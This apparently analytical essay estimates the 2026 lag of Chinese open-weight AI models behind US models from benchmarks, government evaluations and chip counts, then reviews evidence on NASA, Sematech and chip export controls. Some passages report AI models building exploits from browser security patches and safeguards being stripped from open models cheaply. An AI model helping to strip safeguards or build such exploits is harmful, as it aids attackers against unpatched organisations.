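An analyst can express the gap in months by picking a test score and counting the time between the dates when each side first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that puts old and new models on one scale, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly sold closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on November 4. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

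A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when the rival releases something better. It also depends on what counts as a release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, which would make the lag 52 days. The 52-day lag is the best guide to Moonshot's skill, and the 93-day lag is the best guide to where the competition stood in December.

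None of these figures forecasts when Moonshot will catch up with the best model of the day, which on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the longest tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and the closed models' limit doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the limit doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

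### What changes the answer

How far behind a Chinese model appears depends heavily on the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, evaluated an open-weight model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but those questions had become too easy to separate the best models. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. Zhipu had claimed that its model's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's unpublished test put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

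Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests usually show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

Unreleased models also affect the measured lag. Raschka counted from the day the public could use a closed model, and he pointed out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before selling it, the lag would be about four months instead of 64 days. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but comparing only released models still measures just the gap between products.

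Distillation, or training a model on a competitor's answers, affects what a lag means more than how long it is. A company that does this can't copy a model until it has access to that model, so it may follow closely for years without being able to lead. Suspicion of distillation is common. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models. If much of the Chinese progress depends on copying, the lag should widen when American companies get better at blocking it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the lag might reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Whether it grows that much would be a useful test of how much copying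 had contributed.

A user may care more about the cost of a finished task than about the best score. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, by Willison's figures. But a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it uses many more tokens. CAISI concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on cost as well as performance.

A cheap model can also make up for lower skill with more attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model solves 60 percent of problems at $3 per attempt and another solves 40 percent at $1 per attempt. Three independent attempts by the cheaper model also cost $3, and at least one succeeds 78 percent of the time. This works only if something can check the answers, as a computer can for many software and hacking tasks, and if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake.

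### What government testers found

CAISI combines each model's test results into one number using a method designed for school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI publishes, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. So if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should succeed about 91 percent of the time. To measure how far a model lags, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability.

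By this method, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which put it about four months behind. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) evaluated in April, did about as well as GLM-5.2 on the private programming test.

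CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip controls, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation. Its figures are close to those of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers may see a smaller gap.

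The research group Epoch AI has its own indexes, one for general ability and one for cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, and the table compares them with the other estimates. All are for the best open-weight models, which in 2026 were Chinese.

| Source and date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
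| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

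A reasonable summary is that Chinese companies were three to seven months behind in 2026, and probably further behind on tasks they had not prepared their models for. None of these sources found China ahead.

### Is a six-month lag safe?

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee wrote that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both assessments were of Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.3.

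The estimates are closer than they look. The committees relied on a developer's report that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, then five months old, at building exploits, which implies a lag of five months. Building exploits is only one skill, while Epoch AI's index combines several tests. Part of the difference may also come from timing, because a model that was five months behind in September was six months behind by mid-October unless a better one replaced it.

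GLM-5.3 does seem to be a large improvement on GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome. If the developer's comparison is right, Zhipu closed most of that gap with one release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu thought the new model capable enough at hacking to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

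The more important disagreement is about the word "safely." Epoch AI measured how far behind GLM-5.3 was, while the committees worried about what it could do. An attacker doesn't need the best model, only one good enough to break into something. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The committees also noted that someone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars.

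A six-month American lead still helps if defenders use the better models to find and fix flaws first, but it offers little protection to the many organizations that are slow to install fixes. The committees were right about the danger, but their evidence doesn't show that the lead had shrunk well below six months.

### Counting chips

Another way to compare the two countries is by the computing power that goes into their models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images of the site and used the size and number of rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could get rid of, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were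 probably there.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. The site is also growing, from an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to a projected 141,000 in early 2028.

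Two buildings are too small a sample to compare two countries, but national estimates also show a wide gap. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven and the American lead in models at six to nine months. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

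If scores depended only on computing power, China would be much further behind than it is. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, the rate RAND also used. A ninefold shortage is a little more than three halvings, so better methods would take about 25 months to make up for it. The measured lag is a quarter of that or less.

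Chinese companies close the gap in several ways. Training one model takes only a small part of a country's chips, and Horinger has about 40 times the computing power of the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3. A follower can skip many failed experiments because published papers and finished products show which ideas work, and it may also learn from a competitor's answers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a count of chips inside China misses. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post estimate that this rented capacity equals about 1 million H100s in 2026, or a dozen times Horinger's capacity, and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule on remote access.

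The shortage matters more once people want to use a model. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) recounts that within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot ran out of computing power and had to stop taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, and a company that has to turn customers away earns less money for its next model.

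Parrack expects computing power to become more important as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies compete. If four American companies shared a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only a little over twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project, which might not be enough to stay ahead. But there is little sign that Beijing has pooled China's chips.

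Test scores therefore better measure what a rival can do today, while chips are a better guide to how widely it can use its models and perhaps how fast it can improve them. Someone who looked only at scores in July 2026 would have overestimated how close China was, but chips alone would not have led them to expect any of the good Chinese models.

### How much should a surprise change an estimate?

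Officials in a scare have to combine a new event with what they already believed. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which updates the odds that a belief is true by multiplying them by how many times more likely the event was if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is within three months of the United States, which is odds of 1 to 4. A Chinese company then releases an impressive model. If such a release is twice as likely when China is that close as when it is not, the odds become 2 to 4, and the official should raise the estimate to 33 percent. If the release is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 4, or 71 percent. If it is equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 20 percent, however dramatic the news.

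In the first days, it is therefore useful to ask how often the same thing would happen if China were six months behind. A developer's own charts tend to make its model look good in either case, so their ratio should be close to one. A high score on a private test should get a larger ratio because it is hard to fake. A fall in share prices adds little, since investors are mostly reacting to the same reports as everyone else.

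Another mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose five newspapers cover the release and the official treats each article as separate evidence that doubles the odds. The odds would rise from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89 percent. But if all five articles rely on the same test, the odds should double only once, which gives 33 percent. Many scares probably grow this way, even when nobody lies.

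### January 2025

People who followed open-weight models had some warning of DeepSeek's R1. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind the best closed models, by Raschka's count. That December, DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 on a composite score calculated by the research firm SemiAnalysis, just below the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. A good open model was therefore not surprising in itself, but it was more surprising that a Chinese company had built a reasoning model so soon after OpenAI.

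How far R1 lagged depends on which version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it is compared with. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, a count that starts with the release of the o1 preview in September 2024. The full version came out in December, and if R1 matched that one, the lag was only about six weeks. The release dates therefore gave some support both to people who called R1 a near tie and to people who said DeepSeek was four months behind.

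In the first week after the market fell, outsiders could confirm that R1 was good because its weights were public. By January 31 Epoch AI had published an analysis of its design, training and pricing, which found that R1 rivaled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. But nobody outside DeepSeek could check V3's training cost or count the company's chips. An official who had assumed that China was years behind had reason to change that view a lot, while a specialist who had tested V3 in December had much less reason to change theirs.

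R1's performance was real, but later evidence mostly counted against the idea that China was about to catch up. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had been smallest around the time of R1, so that one model was a poor guide to the trend. Extrapolating from V3's seven-month lag to R1's lag of four months, or six weeks, would have predicted a tie by the spring or summer.

### July 2026

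Analysts were better prepared for Kimi K3. In May 2026 Epoch AI had reported an average lag of four months, and on July 8 CAISI put the best open-weight model about six months behind overall. Raschka later measured K3's lag at 95 days, only a few weeks shorter than the recent average. Someone who already accepted Epoch AI's figure should have lowered their estimate slightly.

The first news reports gave a stronger impression. The day after the release, Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Within a week, on July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint independent test of K3's hacking ability, a skill that officials cared about. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most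 serious kind of break-in. The best models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so completing the attack didn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

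These tests were preliminary, and the institutes based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, but the differences were too large to dismiss as noise. Officials could have known by July 23 that K3 was close to the American models in general ability but well behind them in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the contrast. One possible reason is that public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. If so, the weakness might not last, because a developer can train a model for hacking directly.

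The cybersecurity estimate changed because of Zhipu's model, which arrived about a month after K3. In general ability, K3.1 Pro cut the lag at release from 95 days to 64. Someone who reacted strongly to K3 in July would have been partly right about the autumn, though K3 itself gave only weak grounds for that reaction.

In both scares, testers could tell within about a week roughly how good the new model was, but not how the company had made it. Kratsios's accusations against Moonshot concerned its chips and its training data, and investigators can't settle either question from the weights alone. They need sales records for the chips and account records for the alleged copying, which take months to collect. Those were the facts officials needed most when deciding whether tighter chip controls would have made a difference.

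## Did the responses achieve their aims?

A policy can work even if officials adopted it out of alarm over a gap that didn't exist. In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy proposed landing Americans on the moon before the decade was over, and NASA did so in July 1969. But people who call for another Sputnik moment usually promise more than a technical achievement. Obama credited the space race with creating new industries and millions of jobs, and economists have since tested such claims.

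### The counties that got the space contracts

Comparing places that received NASA contracts with places that didn't would be misleading, because NASA was in a hurry and hired companies that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) instead compared places by the technologies they were working on before the space race. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to define what a space program needs, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties were already working on those technologies. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Until the space race began, the industries they identified grew at about the same rate as others.

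Afterward those industries grew much faster. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the difference in employment, output and capital at 35 to 50 percent. But the growth didn't spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and the factories got bigger without becoming much more productive. According to Florida State University (2026), each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

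The 30-cent figure needs some caution. In an earlier draft, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), it was $1.60, compared with a typical figure of about $1.80 for other government spending. In both versions, the space race did no more for the economy than ordinary government spending, but the exact number evidently depends on the method.

Comparing counties also can't detect benefits that spread evenly across the country. If a better electronic component made in California helped factories everywhere equally, output would rise in both groups of counties and the difference between them would stay the same. The study covers contractors in manufacturing and leaves out NASA's own laboratories and its grants to universities. Universities employed only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA projects in 1965, but their ideas may have spread the furthest.

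### What government research returns

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for nationwide effects. They collected Congress's research appropriations for five agencies from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large changes. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each one. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, because the economy might explain what happened next. Technology scares are useful for this method. After Sputnik, for example, Congress raised research budgets for reasons that had little to do with the business cycle.

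They then tracked productivity, meaning output that doesn't come from extra labor and capital, for 15 years after each change. When Congress voted more money for civilian research, productivity didn't change for several years, then rose slowly, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. An increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent, partly because state and local governments also built more schools and roads.

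After removing the effect of that construction, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian research returned 140 to 210 percent a year. The return is so high because the stock of civilian research has averaged only 3.9 percent of GDP, yet increasing it by 1 percent raises output by about 0.06 percent. In an economy of $100, spending another 3.9 cents on research would add about 6 cents of output every year, a return of roughly 150 percent.

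Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in productivity from defense research within 15 years, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Secrecy may keep military ideas from spreading. Defense money also pays for different work, with up to 66 cents of each extra defense dollar going to product development, while up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went to basic research. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a study that found productivity gains from defense research in several rich countries. Productivity figures don't measure whether missiles deter an attack, which is the reason Congress pays for them.

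When Fieldhouse and Mertens used only changes in NASA's budget, they found about the same gain in productivity as for civilian research in general, though it took longer to appear. This is hard to reconcile with the county study. Perhaps space technology helped the whole country so evenly that comparing counties couldn't reveal it. Or perhaps the national estimate reflects something else, because NASA's budget had only one enormous rise and fall, and much else changed in the 1960s. The county study is more convincing about causation but covers fewer of the effects that matter. Civilian research as a whole looks like a very good investment, but there is much weaker evidence that the moon program was.

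The budget data also help assess the worry that money voted in a scare won't last. After civilian research funding increased, spending peaked about six years later and fell below its previous path after 10 to 12 years. Most of the cuts came from development work, while basic research kept its extra money for the full 15 years.

### Graduates of the education act

Congress wanted the National Defense Education Act of 1958 to produce more scientists, engineers and teachers. The best study of its effect on graduates, Rose's *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment* (2016), examines a result its sponsors weren't aiming for. It argues that student aid under this act and the Higher Education Act of 1965 helped start the long rise in women's degrees. People more often credit feminism and Title IX, the 1972 ban on sex discrimination in education. *How Sputnik Sent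 Women to College* (2018), an episode of Duke University's *Ways & Means* podcast, describes the effect as inadvertent and puts the number of women affected in the millions.

The explanation is plausible, because the education benefits for veterans had gone overwhelmingly to men, while women could borrow under the 1958 act on the same terms as men. But many borrowers would have gone to college anyway, since enrollment roughly doubled during the 1960s as incomes rose and the large generation born after the war reached 18. If 100 women graduated with the help of a loan and 70 of them would have found the money elsewhere, the act added 30 graduates.

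It is even less clear how many scientists the act produced. In 2005 the White House science office asked for a review of this question, and *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005) examined four of the act's ten main provisions, including the student loans. The review used existing data and historical texts, which show who received the money better than they show what those people would have done without it. A stronger study would compare students at colleges that received loan money early with similar students at colleges that received it late.

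The evidence for research budgets is better. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when an increase in civilian research funding added 1 percent to the government's research stock, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1 percent about ten years later. That suggests Congress can get more scientists by paying for research, but it doesn't show whether student loans work as well.

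### Sematech's missing $300 million

The US government's main subsidy to the chip industry during the scare over Japan went to Sematech, the chipmakers' research consortium, which cost about $200 million a year. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each company's age and usual practices. The study covered 71 companies, including six of Sematech's 14 members. Membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4 percent of its sales. The members in the sample had $20.7 billion in sales in 1991, so they spent about $300 million less on research that year than they otherwise would have.

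This can look like waste, because the government paid companies to do research together and they did less research. *No Thanks For Sharing*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, used the study this way to dispute a 1992 government audit that had praised Sematech.

Irwin and Klenow thought the companies had mostly stopped duplicating one another's work. If 14 companies were each going to spend $5 million testing the same new machine, for example, Sematech could test it once for $5 million, share the results, and save the industry $65 million. On this reading, Sematech was efficient but the subsidy was unnecessary, because the companies would have good reason to pay for the test themselves. A subsidy makes more sense for research that would help the whole industry but that no company would pay for alone. If Sematech had mainly done that kind of research, members' spending should have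 gone up.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, think this infers too much from one number. Sharing research can also make worthwhile a project that no company would start alone. Suppose a product needs $60 million of early research and $20 million of final development, and would bring in $70 million. A company working alone would lose $10 million. If two companies split the early research, each spends $50 million and makes a $20 million profit, provided their products don't compete. Irwin and Klenow had acknowledged that their reasoning depends on Sematech's research being a substitute for the members' own.

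After Sematech's government subsidy ended in 1996, its members kept paying, and paid more than before. They evidently found Sematech useful and by then didn't need the subsidy. But this doesn't show that they would have started it without help in 1987, when each could have waited for the others to pay.

It is unclear whether Sematech achieved its larger aim of reviving American chipmaking. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing, in return for contributions to Sematech of about $17 million a year. The industry recovered after 1987, but the fall in the dollar, the chip agreement with Japan, and the growing importance of processors over memory may also have contributed. Irwin and Klenow's estimates of Sematech's effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

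### The Intel chips that China didn't get

Export controls have to work against people trying to defeat them, and a case from 2015 shows how hard it is to tell whether they succeed. China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer since 2013, ran on Intel chips, and its builders planned to roughly double its speed with newer ones. In early 2015 the Commerce Department refused Intel a license to export the new chips and put four Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List, because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear weapons.

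In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, replaced Tianhe-2 as the world's fastest supercomputer. It used Chinese processors and performed about 93 quadrillion operations a second on the standard test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2. Many people concluded that the US refusal to license chip exports for Tianhe-2 had backfired by pushing China to make its own chips.

The refusal is unlikely to have prompted TaihuLight. Its engineers would have had about 16 months to design a new processor, manufacture about 41,000 copies and assemble the machine, which normally takes years. The Sunway group, which was separate from the group behind Tianhe-2, had also built a smaller supercomputer with its own chips by 2011. The refusal may have brought the project more money or attention, but the project was almost certainly already under way.

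Tianhe-2 is the better test, and there the refusal did lead the builders to replace some of the Intel parts with a Chinese accelerator. The upgraded machine appeared in the world ranking in 2018, about three years later than planned. Work on even that chip may have begun before the refusal, since the builders were describing it in public by the summer of 2015. Chinese design papers and budgets from 2013 and 2014 would show how far along both chips were by then.

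If the refusal was meant to keep China from getting faster machines, it failed within a year and a half. But TaihuLight had slow memory for a machine of its size, and it scored below Tianhe-2 on a test closer to real scientific work. The refusal may therefore have held back some calculations for longer than the headline ranking suggests.

### The controls on AI chips

Jake Sullivan wanted the October 2022 controls to keep the American lead over China as large as possible. American models had a modest lead of about three to seven months over Chinese ones in 2026. But the United States has a large lead in computing power, perhaps ninefold, though some of it would exist without the controls because American companies spend so much more on data centers.

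Evidence is growing that the chip shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. Tencent told investors in November 2026 that its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, blamed the controls for such delays. Similarly, Moonshot ran out of computing power for new customers in July. However, companies everywhere run short of AI chips, and those that fall behind schedule have a reason to blame the US government.

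The most detailed account is a Reuters report of November 26, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defenses against distillation, and expected the new restrictions on computing to push the release from the end of the year to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all access to foreign data centers.

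The report attributes past delay to defenses against distillation and most future delay to chips. This makes sense because the remote access rule was only a week old, and existing data centers still had months to get licenses. The report is therefore poor evidence that the rule had worked, although headlines about it tended to combine the two causes.

American companies' defenses may also mostly change which models Chinese developers copy. Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If Google and Meta now shut it out too, the delays should get longer.

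Zhipu has meanwhile tried to get better performance from smaller models. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three to four times its size. Brookings had predicted in January 2025 that scarcity would produce this kind of efficiency. But American developers are working on efficiency too, so attributing the gains to the controls would require evidence that Chinese methods improved faster after the controls than before.

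### Smuggled, rented and homemade chips

Chinese companies can make up for the chips they can't buy legally by using smuggled chips, renting chips in other countries or using Chinese ones.

Pensalwar and co-authors write that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips. If each performed as well as an H100, together they would have about three times the estimated capacity of Huawei's big data center in Horinger. The government was more cautious, citing only a risk of diversion when it listed Megaspeed. Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that hiding $10 billion worth of chips would be hard. If the $10 billion figure is right, chips worth that much were hidden for a while, but this did lead to a criminal investigation.

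Renting was probably more important than smuggling, because it was larger and mostly legal. Rented capacity in 2026 was estimated at 1 million H100s' worth, four times the smuggling figure. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, the controls up to November 2026 raised the cost of the model that caused that year's scare and moved the work to other countries, but did little to stop it.

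Early signs after the November rule suggest that Chinese customers are leaving. The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia were looking for American clients to replace them. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips for an hour fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. The drop could have other causes, but it is what we would expect if a large group of renters had begun to withdraw.

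Chinese chip production has grown, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and some of it depended on processors that TSMC had unknowingly made. The controls on chipmaking machines have worked better for the most advanced chips than for older ones. China has never been able to buy the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest circuits, but it stockpiled older equipment. In the first half of 2024, nearly half of the new systems sold by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market, went to China.

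The controls probably did speed up China's effort to build its own chips in one respect. The Chinese government had been financing a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, when it set up a national investment fund, but Chinese technology companies preferred to buy from Nvidia. Once they couldn't rely on American supplies, they had a reason to accept worse Chinese chips, and Huawei gained customers it could learn from. This is a real disadvantage for the United States, although it may take many years to matter.

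### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion after the government restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, because it had made the H20 for China and had few other buyers. Sales of its other chips suffered less. As long as customers elsewhere will buy every advanced chip that factories can produce, a ban on sales to China mostly changes who receives the chips. Nvidia's revenue rose almost fivefold between its 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, a period that includes the two main rounds of controls. The cost would grow if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei used a protected home market to become a serious competitor elsewhere.

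Suppliers that lacked Nvidia's good luck did worse. Economists including Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American companies lost about $130 billion in market value after export controls were imposed on their Chinese customers. That estimate covers many kinds of technology and reflects the losses investors expected. But the economists also found lower profits and employment at these companies, which also stopped supplying some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. They found no sign that the companies had replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

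### Measuring against a world nobody saw

Judging whether each policy worked means guessing what would have happened without it. Economists could study the space race and Sematech by comparing places or companies that the policy affected with others that it didn't. This is harder for the chip controls because they cover all of China, and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison.

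Comparing Chinese developers could partly separate the effect of the November rule from that of defenses against distillation, because the developers depend on foreign data centers to different degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that rents most of its chips abroad goes from releasing a new model every 6 months to every 11, while a company with its own chips in China goes from 6 to 8. Both face the same defenses against distillation, so those defenses might explain the two-month slowdown they share. The first company's additional three-month slowdown would be a fair first estimate of the rule's effect. The comparison would work only if both companies had relied on distillation equally and neither changed its plans for other reasons.

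Rental prices for chips would also help show whether the controls work. If the controls make chips scarce in China, an hour on an H100 should cost more in Shanghai than in Texas. A premium of 10 percent rather than 100 percent would mean that smuggling and older stocks had filled most of the gap. Researchers would need to adjust the prices for electricity, taxes and the risk of buying illegal goods, but a series going back to 2022 would show when the controls began to have an effect.

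The most useful figures on Chinese chips are how many working processors Huawei gets from each silicon wafer and how many wafers SMIC makes for it. These would show how soon China could do without Nvidia, a central question in the dispute over selling the H200. Account records from American AI companies would show how much Zhipu and Moonshot had copied before the defenses improved. Without those records, supporters of chip controls and supporters of better defenses can both take credit for the same delay.

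### Did haste make policies worse?

The cases offer little evidence that hasty policies do worse. Eisenhower's advisers put NASA together within months, and it reached the moon. Officials worked on the October 2022 chip rule for more than a year, but it still allowed Nvidia to sell the A800 and H800 to China. The Diffusion Rule was long and elaborate, and the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

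Congress rushed through its satellite controls in 1998 and had to loosen them fifteen years later. The H20 restriction of April 2025 lasted only about three months, but a trade deal and Nvidia's lobbying ended it, so more careful drafting wouldn't have saved it.

The kind of policy seems to matter more than the speed. NASA could lose rockets and try again for eleven years, and it started with NACA's laboratories and experienced staff. An export control gives the other side time to adapt, whether officials wrote it in a week or a year. Nvidia redesigned its chips, Huawei found other suppliers, and Chinese developers rented computing power abroad. Preparation helps with foreseeable gaps, such as the one that let Nvidia sell the H800, but officials also need enough staff to notice new gaps and the authority to close them quickly. BIS had trouble with both in 2026.
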